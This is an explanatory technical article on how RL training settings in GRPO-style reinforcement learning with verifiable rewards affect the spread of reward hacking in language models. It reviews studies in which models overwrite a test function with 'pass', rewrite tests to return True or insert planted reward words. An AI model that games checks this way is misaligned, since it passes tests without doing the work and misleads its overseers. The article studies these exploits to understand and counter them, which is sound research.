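# How KL Penalties, Clipping Bounds, Entropy Bonuses and Repeated Updates Affect the Spread of Reward Hacking

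## What are these training settings, and what does it mean for an exploit to spread?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems and programming exercises. The program compares the model's answer with a known solution or runs it against tests, and the result becomes the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the model to make answers like the rewarded ones more likely. This can change a model a great deal. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that one model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during such training.

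Part of the method's appeal is that a program seems harder to fool than a reward model, the second neural network that earlier reinforcement learning for language models used to predict which answers people would prefer. Training with a reward model often ended in answers that it scored too highly. DeepSeek-AI avoided neural reward models on its reasoning tasks for that reason. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that many later projects borrow from, gives the same reason for rewarding the correctness of the final answer directly.

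But programs have gaps too. An exploit, or hack, is an answer that the checker accepts although it does not do the intended task. It earns the same reward as an honest solution, which the checker accepts because it does the task, so an exploit that turns up by chance in one answer out of a thousand can become the model's usual behaviour. How quickly this happens may depend on four training settings: a penalty for drifting from the starting model, a limit on how far each update can go, a bonus for varied output, and the number of updates the algorithm makes before it samples new answers.

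### A test function that always passes

*Steering RL Training* built a coding environment with one deliberate loophole and trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in it. The tasks were medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. One asks for the median of two sorted arrays, with a limit on running time. Its prompt ends by mentioning that the evaluation will call a function named `run_tests()`. The environment defines this function, which contains the real test cases as assertions, statements that raise an error if a condition is false.

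The model's own code can redefine `run_tests()`, overwriting the original. A model that cannot work out the median can therefore write anything as its solution and add a `run_tests()` containing only `pass`, which does nothing. The checker calls this function, no error occurs, and the answer earns the same reward as a correct one. The trained models also produced slightly more elaborate exploits, such as printing the test results instead of checking them, or writing wrong test cases to match a wrong solution.

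The model isn't told in the prompt that overwriting is possible, and before training it hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of its answers. After 200 training steps, it hacked in about 79% of answers on the evaluation problems. Models trained the same way but without the loophole stayed at about 0%, which is good evidence that the reward produced the behaviour. The researchers switched off the model's reasoning mode to save compute, so the experiment is only a stand-in for the training of reasoning models.

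### How GRPO scores an answer

The project trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples several complete answers to the same prompt. Each answer is a rollout, and the rollouts on one prompt form a group. The algorithm compares each rollout with the rest of its group, and the result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage:

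$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Here R_i is the reward of rollout i, and G is the number of rollouts in the group. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose that in a group of sixteen answers, the size used in the Qwen project, fifteen fail and one overwrites the tests. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the mean is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.24. The exploit's advantage is then about +3.9, and each failure gets about −0.26. (These figures are simple arithmetic and leave out a small extra reward that the project gave for correct formatting.) If one of the fifteen were an honest solution instead, it and the exploit would each get about +2.6, because the formula uses only the rewards. If all sixteen earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the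 group would have no effect on the model.

GRPO also gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout the same advantage, so the tokens that open the fake `run_tests()` get the same credit as the import lines above them. The algorithm starts to treat them differently only over many rollouts, as some tokens appear in rewarded rollouts more consistently than others.

### The objective and the four settings

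The advantage enters an objective, a quantity that training tries to raise by changing the model's parameters. With all the settings in place it reads:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\text{mean}_{i}\ \text{mean}_{t}\,\big(C_{i,t}-\beta D_{i,t}+\alpha H_{i,t}\big)\Big]$$

$$C_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})A_i\big)$$

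The DeepSeekMath original has a single ε for both clip bounds and no entropy term. The symbols mean the following.

- θ stands for the model's parameters, and π_θ for the probabilities that the model with those parameters assigns to each possible next token, given the prompt q and the tokens so far.
- i counts through the G rollouts of a group, and t through the tokens of one rollout. Mean_t averages over those tokens and mean_i over the rollouts. The 𝔼 takes the average over prompts and over the groups that the model samples for them.
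- ρ_{i,t} is the probability ratio: the probability of token t under the model as it now stands, divided by its probability under π_old, the copy of the model that wrote the rollouts.
- ε_low and ε_high are the clip bounds. The clip function replaces a ratio below 1 − ε_low or above 1 + ε_high with the nearer of those two limits. C_{i,t}, the part of the objective that carries the reward, is the smaller of two products: the advantage times the ratio, and the advantage times the clipped ratio.
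- D_{i,t} measures drift from π_ref, the reference model, which is usually a frozen copy of the starting model. Its formula is x − log x − 1, where x is the token's probability under π_ref divided by its probability under π_θ. It equals zero when the two models agree and is positive otherwise. The weight β sets what the drift costs.
- H_{i,t} is the entropy of the model's choice at token t, −Σ π_θ(v) log π_θ(v) over all tokens v in the vocabulary. It is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and near zero when one token takes nearly all of it. The weight α sets what the spread earns.

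The number of updates per batch, which DeepSeekMath writes as μ, is set in the training loop rather than in the formula. The algorithm copies the current model into π_old, samples a batch of rollouts, scores them, and then takes μ gradient steps, small changes to θ that raise the objective, before it samples again. Many recipes split the batch into mini-batches and take one step on each, so each rollout is used once, but the model has already changed by the time it reaches the later mini-batches. Others pass over the same rollouts several times. Either way, every ratio equals 1 at the first step after sampling, so the clip can't take effect until the second.

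Developers added these settings for reasons that had little to do with fake tests. The KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the measure of difference that D estimates), has the most closely related purpose. The DeepSeekMath paper presents it as the standard guard against over-optimising a reward model, which means raising the score past the point where it still tracks quality. The clip is meant to stabilise training by keeping each round of updates close to the model that wrote the rollouts. DAPO's variant, clip-higher, raises only the upper bound, so that the probabilities of unlikely tokens can increase more.

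The entropy bonus keeps the model's choices varied. *Reinforced Graph of Thoughts* (2026), a project that trains a small agent to organise a language model's prompts, sets the bonus's weight, α, at 0.03 to "maintain sufficient exploration". Developers worry about entropy collapse, in which the model's choices narrow early in training until nearly every rollout is the same.

Taking several updates per batch gets more training out of rollouts, which are slow to generate. In a typical run for *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of fully open models, each training step lasted about 1,000 seconds. Generating the rollouts filled all of that time, while the updates needed only 125 seconds.

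### What published recipes use

The DAPO team removed the KL penalty. They argued that a model must move far from where it began to learn long chains of reasoning, so restricting that movement serves no purpose. *GLM-4.5* (2025), the report on a large open model for reasoning and coding, also describes reasoning training using GRPO without the KL term. *AgentMath* (2025) omits the term "to facilitate exploration". The Olmo 3 developers call the omission common practice and say it led to neither over-optimisation nor instability in their training. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) uses the name GRPO for an objective with two clip bounds and no KL term, although the original GRPO had one bound and the penalty.

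*Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA, 2025), which describes very long training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, favors keeping a small KL penalty. It reports that the penalty kept training stable, helped prevent entropy collapse, and reduced overfitting to "spurious reward signals", a phrase that fairly describes the reward from an exploit. According to the paper, the case for removing the penalty often applies to base models, which have had no further training, whereas NVIDIA's model could already reason step by step when reinforcement learning began. Olmo 3 does not fit that explanation well, because its developers also started from a model that already reasoned and dropped the penalty without trouble. The models differ in size and the runs in length, so neither result refutes the other.

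The table compares these recipes with several others, and a blank cell in it does not mean zero. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes Olmo 3's predecessor, which used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm from which GRPO takes its clip. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) combines rewards for single steps with rewards for final answers. *Leum-VL Technical Report* (2026) is about a model trained mostly on perception tasks, and *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) is about agents. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) studies why outputs become uniform, and *EPIC* (2026) proposes a new clipping rule.

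| Recipe | KL weight β | Clip bounds (ε_low / ε_high) | Entropy weight α | Updates per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | 0.04 | | | 1 |
| *2 OLMo 2 Furious* | 0.03 to 0.1, by model | 0.2 / 0.2 | | |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, first RL stage | 0.001 | 10 / 10 | | 16 |
| *DAPO* | none | 0.2 / 0.28 | | 16 |
| *Scaling Up RL* | 0.0001 | 0.2 / 0.4 | | 4 |
| *GLM-4.5* | none | | | |
| *Beyond Correctness* | 0.001 | 0.2 / 0.28 or 0.2 / 0.2, by model | 0.001 | 4 |
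| *Olmo 3* | none | upper above lower | | |
| *Leum-VL Technical Report* | none | | | 1 |
| *OpenClaw-RL* | 0.01 | 0.2 / 0.28 | 0 | |
| *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* | 0 | | | |
| *EPIC* | 0.001 | | 0 | 8 |

Five of the twelve recipes run without a KL penalty. The four that came after DAPO and kept the penalty use a coefficient of 0.01 or lower, compared with 0.04 in the original GRPO. Twelve recipes is a small sample, but it shows that a strong penalty is no longer the default.

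The numbers in the β column are only roughly comparable, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the advantage. The Olmo 3 developers, for example, do not divide the advantage by the standard deviation, so the same β would have a different weight in their objective. DeepSeek-AI replaced the reference model with the latest model every 400 steps, and the NVIDIA team reset theirs from time to time, which weakens the constraint to stay near the starting model whatever β is. In *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026), the reference can be as recent as the previous batch. A KL term of that kind serves the purpose of the clip and does little to keep the model near its starting point. Drift can also stay small without a penalty, as it did for Leum-VL, whose measured divergence from the reference stayed below 0.3 over 150 training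 steps.

DeepSeek-AI uses a clip value of 10, where 0.2 is usual. Taken literally in the formula, this lets a token's probability grow to 11 times its starting value within one batch before the upper bound takes effect, instead of 1.2 times. The lower bound becomes −9, which has no effect because a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative. The company warns that a smaller value cuts off the gradient for many tokens and hurts performance, while a larger one may make training unstable.

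Only the Beyond Correctness recipe in the table has an entropy bonus above zero, and it is small. Most of the developers who worry about entropy collapse rely instead on the upper clip bound or, like NVIDIA, on the KL penalty.

Much of the move away from the KL penalty rests on the assumption that the checker's reward signal is exact. The diversity-collapse study explicitly sets β to zero because earlier work found that the penalty can do harm when the signal is exact. That assumption is reasonable for a mathematics problem whose answer is a single integer, but it is false in the Qwen environment, where the checker passes code that solves nothing.

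Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that the KL penalty was meant to prevent reward hacking by keeping the model close to its starting point. They warn that dropping it is risky when the reward comes from a reward model or from a language model acting as judge. The warning also applies to some RLVR recipes. By a count of Olmo 3's published data mix, about a fifth of the prompts in the reinforcement-learning data for its reasoning models are general chat, and a language model scores the answers to those.

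### Discovery, speed and level

An exploit "spreads" in a sense that covers three quantities, and a setting can change one of them while leaving the others alone.

An exploit can spread only after the model samples it, because reward reinforces only sampled answers. At the Qwen project's starting rate of 0.09%, one rollout in about 1,100 contains a hack or an attempt at one, and a group of sixteen has about a 1.4% chance of containing at least one. These figures assume that rollouts are independent and that the rate is equal across prompts, though real rates seldom are. The model found the exploit in every run without a safeguard. When the researchers added monitors that penalised or discarded suspected hacks, hacking in most runs either stayed suppressed or rose to between 40% and 60% of answers. Because outcomes split this way, settings should be compared by the share of runs in which the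 exploit takes hold, and one or two runs per setting are weak evidence.

Speed is the number of steps that an exploit takes to become common. The project marked a run as hacked once exploits outnumbered correct answers within a training step, which happened after roughly 80 to 100 steps. A model that solves few problems will meet this criterion sooner. A hundred gradient steps span about six rounds of fresh rollouts in the DeepSeek-R1 recipe and a hundred rounds in Leum-VL's. An experiment that varies the number of updates per batch can therefore make hacking look faster or slower depending on whether it counts gradient steps or rollout rounds.

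The level is the hack rate (the share of rollouts that use an exploit) at the end of training. The 79% in the Qwen experiment excludes another 14% of answers that overwrote the test function but also solved the problem. These are not exploits by the definition above, but they bring the share of answers that tampered with the tests to about 93%. The level can vary a good deal even when the model learns the exploit in every run. When the researchers changed the prompt to explain that `run_tests()` raises an error if any test fails, the model still learned to hack within 200 steps, but the final rate was only about 21%, in a single run.

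The final hack rate also depends on when training stops. If a setting only delays an exploit, the rate will be low at step 200 but might be high at step 400, so a single measurement at the end cannot distinguish delay from prevention. Telling them apart requires measuring the hack rate at every step, over runs long enough for the curve to level off.

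## How fast does a rare exploit spread when nothing holds it back?

Without a KL penalty, clipping, an entropy bonus or repeated updates, how fast an exploit spreads depends mostly on how often the language model already produces it and how often honest solutions earn the same reward. A small calculation, the two-outcome model, shows both effects.

### The two-outcome model

Suppose a single token determines the reward. In the Qwen environment, it might be the token that starts a second definition of `run_tests()`. The language model picks this token with probability q and receives a reward of 1 from the checker if it does, and 0 otherwise.

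A language model computes its probabilities from scores called logits, and training changes the logits. The exploit's spread is therefore easiest to track through its log-odds, z = log(q/(1 − q)), which is 0 when q is 50% and about −6.4 when q is 0.16%.

GRPO is a policy-gradient method, because it adjusts probabilities according to advantages. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, analysed the basic version. Each step changes an action's logit by the learning rate times the action's probability times its advantage, which here is its reward minus the average reward. The exploit has probability q. The average reward is also q, so the exploit's advantage is 1 − q. The push on its log-odds is then

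$$\Delta z = k\,q(1-q)$$

where k absorbs the learning rate and other constants. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, derived the same product for a choice between two actions.

The factor q appears because training can reinforce only the exploits that the language model samples. The factor 1 − q appears because an exploit used in nearly every rollout scores barely above average. The push toward the exploit is therefore largest when half of rollouts use it, and tiny when almost none or almost all do.

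The probability itself changes even more unevenly, because a given change in log-odds moves q by an amount that is also proportional to q(1 − q). The growth rate of q is kq²(1 − q)², which is about 24,000 times larger at 50% than at 0.16%. Integrating it gives the number of steps T that the exploit needs to go from a starting probability q₀ to 50%:

$$kT=\frac{1}{q_0}-\frac{1}{1-q_0}+2\log\frac{1-q_0}{q_0}$$

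For a rare exploit the first term dominates, so halving the starting probability roughly doubles the wait. Starting from 0.16%, the exploit spends 83% of the time getting to 1%, another 15% getting to 10%, and only 2% going from 10% to 50%. Someone who watched the hack rate would see almost nothing for most of the run. (All figures for the two-outcome model are arithmetic from these equations, not measurements.)

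### Finding the exploit in the first place

The equations describe an average over infinitely many rollouts, but a real batch may contain no copy of the exploit. If rollouts are independent and each has probability q of containing the exploit, the chance that at least one of n rollouts contains it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. An exploit with probability 0.16% appears in about 1.3% of groups of 8 and about 18.5% of batches of 128, so roughly four out of five batches of 128 give training no information about the exploit.

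Even so, the first copy appears after about five batches on average. At this frequency, most of the time goes into growing the exploit after it first appears. Discovery takes a larger share of the time for rarer exploits. An exploit with a probability of one in a million would take about 7,800 batches of 128 to appear once, far longer than the 200-step Qwen runs.

Luck also matters most at the start. One run may sample the exploit twice in its first few batches while another run with identical settings does not sample it in those batches, and the exploit will take longer to start spreading quickly in the second run.

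### When an honest solution earns the same reward

Now add an honest solution, which the language model produces with probability p and which the checker also accepts. The pass rate is V = p + q, and all other answers fail. The exploit and the honest solution have the same advantage, 1 − V, but the update multiplies it by each one's own probability. The exploit's logit rises by kq(1 − V) and the honest solution's by kp(1 − V), so the log of their ratio changes by

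$$\Delta \log\frac{q}{p}=k\,(q-p)(1-V)$$

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) derive this drift in *Wrong the Same Way* for any two equally rewarded answers to one prompt. The more common answer gains on the other.

If a language model solves a problem honestly 20% of the time and exploits it 0.16% of the time, the exploit starts as 0.8% of the accepted answers. By the time the honest solution reaches 99%, the exploit's share has fallen to about 0.04%. On a problem that the model solves honestly only 0.02% of the time, the same exploit starts eight times as common as the honest solution and takes over. So whether an exploit spreads depends on the difficulty of the problem as well as the exploit's starting frequency.

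The factor 1 − V means that the ratio changes only while some answers fail, and it stops changing once nearly all of them pass. A leftover exploit then survives at a low rate, because the reward does not penalize it.

This result assumes small, exact gradient steps. Li and colleagues point out that under Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each parameter's update, an exploit that starts behind the correct answer can overtake it. The derivation also treats each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them, so an exploit learned on hard problems can carry over to easy ones.

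### A planted keyword

The most direct measurement of the effect of starting frequency is in Prime Intellect's blog post *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (May 2026). Prime Intellect trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about one billion parameters, for 100 steps with batches of 128 on prompts that asked for short pieces of prose. The reward was a weighted sum of a visible part, which scored the response against the instructions, and a hidden part, which rewarded the response if it contained a certain word. The prompt never mentioned the hidden part. The word was unrelated to the task, so including it for reward is an exploit that a program can count without judgment.

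The prompt in the frequency experiment asked only for a story about an ancient forest. The researchers did one training run for each of several planted words, ranging from very unlikely in such a story to almost unavoidable. The last column of the table shows the two-outcome model's predictions, with k set so that the prediction for "midnight" matches the measured result.

| Planted word | Starting frequency | Chance that a batch of 128 contains it | Measured steps to 50% | Steps in the two-outcome model |
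|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 18.5% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 161 |
| copper | 0.31% | 33% | 45 | 84 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 45% | 44 | 56 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 87% | 18 | 18 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | nearly 100% | 11 | 4 |
| whisper | 83.59% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The two-outcome model correctly predicts the order of the words and that the rarest is delayed rather than blocked, but it exaggerates the differences between them. It predicts that "Tuesday" should take about 38 times as long as "forgotten", while the measured ratio is a little over 9. Rare words grew faster than predicted and common ones slower. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges the update when few rollouts in a group earn the reward. This would produce an error in the observed direction.

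The starting frequencies are also less certain than they look. All six match whole-number counts out of 640 (1, 2, 3, 10, 50 and 535), which suggests that they come from samples of about that size. If so, the figure for "Tuesday" is based on a single story, and "copper" and "ocean" differ by only one story.

Prime Intellect concludes from the table that above 1%, each doubling of the starting frequency saves three to five steps, and that below 1% the relationship flattens. The evidence for this is weak, because only two words above 1% had any room to spread, and below 1% "Tuesday" took more than twice as long as "copper". The conclusion that there is "no rarity floor" also goes beyond what was tested, since the rarest word occurred once in about 640 stories. The runs do show that a starting frequency of 0.16% isn't low enough to be safe, at least for a one-word exploit.

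In another experiment, the researchers used "silver" as the planted word and measured how much the hidden reward varied within groups of rollouts. The word's frequency stayed near zero, then climbed to about half over roughly 20 steps. The variance peaked within two steps of take-off, when between 34% and 58% of responses contained the word, then collapsed as the responses became alike. This pattern is expected because the variance of a yes-or-no reward is q(1 − q), the same expression as the push in the two-outcome model. But it is weak support for the theory, because a yes-or-no reward always varies most near 50%, and the post defines take-off as the point where the word passes 50%.

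### Task difficulty

The researchers also varied the visible task while keeping "silver" as the exploit. The instructions were a list of checks, such as writing exactly five sentences, using no commas and keeping everything in lowercase. "Silver" reached 50% soonest, after 38 steps, when the response had to pass every check to earn any visible reward, which the language model almost never managed. It took 47 steps when only the easiest check counted and 51 when passing any one check was enough. In both runs the visible reward was at its maximum from the start. Hacking spread most slowly when the visible reward could still improve, taking 58 steps when the reward was the average over all the checks and 77 when it was the average over seven.

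Hacking became stronger when the researchers made the exploit conflict with the task by banning any word containing the letter "v", including the hidden word "silver". Prime Intellect's explanation is that the rule capped the visible reward, and once that reward stopped improving, using "silver" was the only way left to score higher.

The fast hacking on the hardest task fits the odds calculation, since an exploit has the advantage when honest attempts fail. The fast hacking on the easiest tasks does not contradict it, because the calculation assumes that an exploit and an honest solution both get a reward of 1, so an exploit gains nothing extra on an easy task. On these tasks, a perfect response still gets a higher reward if it also contains "silver". Easy tasks should therefore protect against exploits that replace the work, but not against those that add a bonus to it.

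Two experiments support the first half of that for exploits that replace the work. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with another language model judging the answers. This is not strictly RLVR, but the judges had checkable loopholes. Some accepted a lone "{" as a correct answer. The researchers planted 14 such patterns in the fine-tuning data, each at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and then ran GRPO for 300 steps. In their main comparison, an exploit took hold in 7 of 12 runs on hard problems, which the untrained model solved about 17% of the time, and in none of the 12 matching runs on easy problems, which it solved about 76% of the time.

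The second experiment, in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), used a coding environment. An easier dataset slowed hacking and lowered its final rate. The researchers then doubled the training from 400 to 800 steps to test whether the hacking was only delayed, but the rates barely changed. We would expect this from the factor 1 − V, although other explanations are possible.

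### How far the predictions hold

Lyu and colleagues also provide a better test of the starting-frequency prediction than the keyword table. They multiplied how often the starting model produced each pattern by how often the judge accepted it, which gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. Across the 12 main runs in which an exploit took hold, the onset step was almost exactly inversely proportional to that number (a slope of −1.03 on logarithmic scales, where the two-outcome model gives about −1 for rare exploits). Their onset criterion was a rise of five percentage points, not 50%, so the test covers the slow early stretch where the prediction should work best. The fit leaves out the runs in which no exploit took off within 300 steps.

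Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found a looser relationship between the initial hack rate and the time to reach 50% in 325 runs on LeetCode problems with two small Qwen3 models. Some models that hacked more often before training took longer to reach 50%, and changing the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of rollouts per prompt shifted the onset for the same starting model. Onset also varied between repeated runs of the same recipe. Using five runs of a recipe to predict the median onset of five others gave an average error of about 24%. Their simulator, which tracks the chances of a correct answer, a hack or anything else on each prompt and takes its growth rates from real runs, cut the error to about 11%.

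That much noise is a reason for caution about Prime Intellect's results, which give one figure per configuration. A gap such as 47 against 51 steps could easily be chance. The experiments used a one-billion-parameter model and an artificial exploit, and the longest run was 100 steps. The company also sells training services. Its post advertises that one of these experiments costs $0.64 and announces free credits for others to run experiments on its platform. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but the company benefits if readers conclude that small, cheap runs capture how reward hacking works.

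### How supervised data can plant an exploit

An earlier stage of training may set the exploit's starting frequency. Developers often fine-tune a model on example answers, usually written by a stronger model, before reinforcement learning begins. Schaul and colleagues show that this kind of supervised learning lacks the extra factor q found in reinforcement learning. The push towards a demonstrated action is proportional to 1 − q, so it is strongest when the action is rare. If a share c of the examples shows the exploit, the average push on its log-odds is c(1 − q) − (1 − c)q = c − q, so q moves towards c. Supervised training can therefore raise an exploit's frequency past the range where reinforcement learning is slowest. In the two-outcome model, starting from 1.2% instead of 0.01% shortens the time to 50% by a factor of about 110.

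Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) observed something close to this by accident in *Countdown-Code*. Their task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit two Python files, one for its solution and one containing the test, so it can pass by solving the puzzle, changing the target to a number it can reach, or rewriting the test to always return `True`.

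The researchers collected about 16,000 example answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were hacks, because o4-mini sometimes rewrote the test when it couldn't find a solution. Filtering by the test result could not remove the hacks because they passed too.

Only two of eight models learned to hack when they went straight into reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on example answers that included hacks before starting reinforcement learning. These models almost never hacked at first, but most of those with seven or eight billion parameters began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked in 96% of its answers in the final evaluation. When the researchers repeated this model's training with the hacks removed from the examples, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about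 78% of the puzzles. This comparison is the strongest evidence that the hacks in the examples caused the later hacking.

The researchers also trained three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. All three models began hacking earlier when the share of hacks was higher. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hack rate of about 80% with every mixture, so the share affected only how quickly it got there. The two Qwen models levelled off at a lower hack rate with 5% hacks than with 10% or 20%.

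Starting frequency does not fully explain these results. Llama-3.1-8B was given the same contaminated examples but hardly hacked, and the researchers could only suggest differences in its earlier training as a reason. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B stopped using honest solutions they were already producing, although the odds calculation for a single prompt predicts that a rare exploit should lose to a common honest solution. Rewriting the test works on every puzzle, while each honest solution works on only one, and the single-prompt calculation leaves out that advantage.

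## What does a KL penalty do to a rare exploit in theory?

At the weights that developers use, a KL penalty barely holds back an exploit on a prompt that the language model cannot solve honestly. On a prompt that it can solve, the penalty tends to preserve the ratio of exploits to honest solutions that the reference model had. Both results follow from a formula for the best policy under the penalty. (A policy is the full set of probabilities that a model gives to its possible answers.)

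### The optimum

Consider a single prompt. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives answer y, and r(y) the reward for that answer. KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers that the policy itself samples, so the penalised objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]$$

Since r(y) equals β log e^{r(y)/β}, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

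$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y)e^{r(y)/β} over all answers. Dividing by Z turns these products into probabilities that add up to 1, which define a policy π*:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The term β log Z does not depend on π, so the objective is highest where the KL term is zero, at π = π*. In words, the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats this as an update of beliefs, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. (An entropy bonus fits the same algebra, because it amounts to a KL penalty towards the uniform distribution.)

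Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in diffusion models, states the result for any two samples:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\Big)$$

### Equal rewards keep their odds

An exploit and an honest solution both earn a reward of 1, so the exponential factor in their odds is 1 and the odds stay the same as in the reference model. Li and colleagues call RLVR at this optimum a filter. For every β above zero, it raises the total probability of the accepted answers without changing their relative probabilities.

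In the two-outcome calculations, the model solves one problem honestly 20% of the time and exploits it 0.16% of the time. Without a penalty, the exploit's share of accepted answers fell from 0.8% to about 0.04%, but at the KL optimum it stays at 0.8%. On the harder problem, which the model solves honestly only 0.02% of the time, the exploit ends up with 89% of accepted answers and the honest solution keeps 11%, whereas without the penalty the exploit displaces the honest solution. These figures are calculated from the formula. The penalty keeps the rarer accepted answer from losing share, and on easy problems that answer is the exploit.

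The mix of honest solutions and exploits among accepted answers is also preserved only within each prompt. Suppose a model solves one prompt honestly 90% of the time and never exploits it, and exploits another 0.1% of the time but never solves it honestly. Exploits begin as about 0.1% of all accepted answers. With a weak penalty, nearly every answer to both prompts passes at the optimum, so exploits make up about half of the accepted answers, although the mix on neither prompt has changed. Li and colleagues found a milder version of this in a small multiplication task whose checker also accepts planted wrong answers. Pure filtering raised the pooled share of hacks among accepted answers by 5.7 percentage points without changing the share on any prompt.

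The formula depends only on the reward and the reference probability, not on whether an answer that passes the checker is correct. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but whether it moves towards honest solutions depends on the checker and on which solutions the reference model already tended to produce. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes a similar distinction for regularisation penalties in general, between what they control and what they guarantee about correctness.

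### How strong the penalty would have to be

On a prompt with no honest solution, the exploit competes only with failures. Let q₀ be its probability under the reference model. The exploit earns 1 and everything else earns 0, so its odds at the optimum are

$$\frac{q^*}{1-q^*}=\frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\,e^{1/\beta}$$

The exploit stays below half of all answers only if

$$\beta>\frac{1}{\ln\big((1-q_0)/q_0\big)}$$

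This threshold is about 0.145 for an exploit that the reference model produces once in a thousand answers, and about 0.072 for one it produces once in a million. Letting the exploit reach half of all answers is also a lenient standard. Keeping the one-in-a-thousand exploit below 1% requires a β above about 0.43.

Published recipes that keep the penalty mostly set β to 0.01 or less. *DeepSeekMath* uses 0.04, which makes e^{1/β} about 72 billion if a passing answer earns a reward of 1. At the optimum, an exploit would then stay below half of answers only if it started rarer than about one in 72 billion. The highest value among the recipes described earlier, 0.1 for one of the OLMo 2 models, would raise that threshold to about one in 22,000. The formula contains only the ratio r/β, so doubling the reward for a pass has the same effect as halving β.

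GRPO changes this ratio by dividing each advantage by the group's standard deviation. In groups of sixteen, a pass-or-fail reward has a standard deviation between about 0.24 and 0.5 if the group contains both outcomes. In the two-outcome model, dividing by it therefore makes the reward's average push two to four times stronger without changing the penalty. A β of 0.04 then behaves like a β of 0.01 to 0.02 in the formulas above.

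The q₀ in the threshold is the reference model's probability of producing the whole exploit, summed over every possible wording. If the exploit depends on three choices in a row, each with a reference probability of 1%, then q₀ is one in a million. A KL penalty therefore holds back an elaborate exploit more easily than a one-word exploit of the kind Prime Intellect planted, but the threshold changes slowly with q₀ because it depends on the logarithm.

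Replacing the reference model during training weakens the penalty further. If each round of training reaches its optimum and that optimum becomes the next reference, every round multiplies the exploit's odds by e^{1/β}, so n rounds have the same effect as one round with β/n. With a β of 0.5, the one-in-a-thousand exploit would reach 0.7% with a fixed reference, but about 96% after five rounds with a fresh reference each time. Real runs do not reach the optimum between resets, so this calculation exaggerates the effect. Ackermann and colleagues also found that, in training with a reward model, resets led to regions where the reward model was more accurate, a benefit the formula leaves out.

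### The penalty that GRPO applies

Everything so far assumes that training follows the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref). With GRPO's version of the penalty it does not.

*DeepSeekMath* describes two places to put the penalty. PPO subtracts β log(π_θ/π_ref) from the reward at each token. GRPO leaves the reward unchanged and subtracts a drift term, β(x − log x − 1) with x = π_ref/π_θ, from the objective. DeepSeek did this to keep the advantage calculation simple. Both penalties average to β KL(π_θ‖π_ref) over fresh samples from π_θ, so the choice seems to make little difference.

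But a change to the model's parameters affects this average in two ways: it changes the value of the expression at each token, and it changes how often the model samples each token. GRPO's software differentiates the expression and so accounts only for the change in value. The gradient it adds for a sampled token is

$$-\beta\,\nabla_\theta\,(x-\log x-1)=-\beta\Big(1-\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$$

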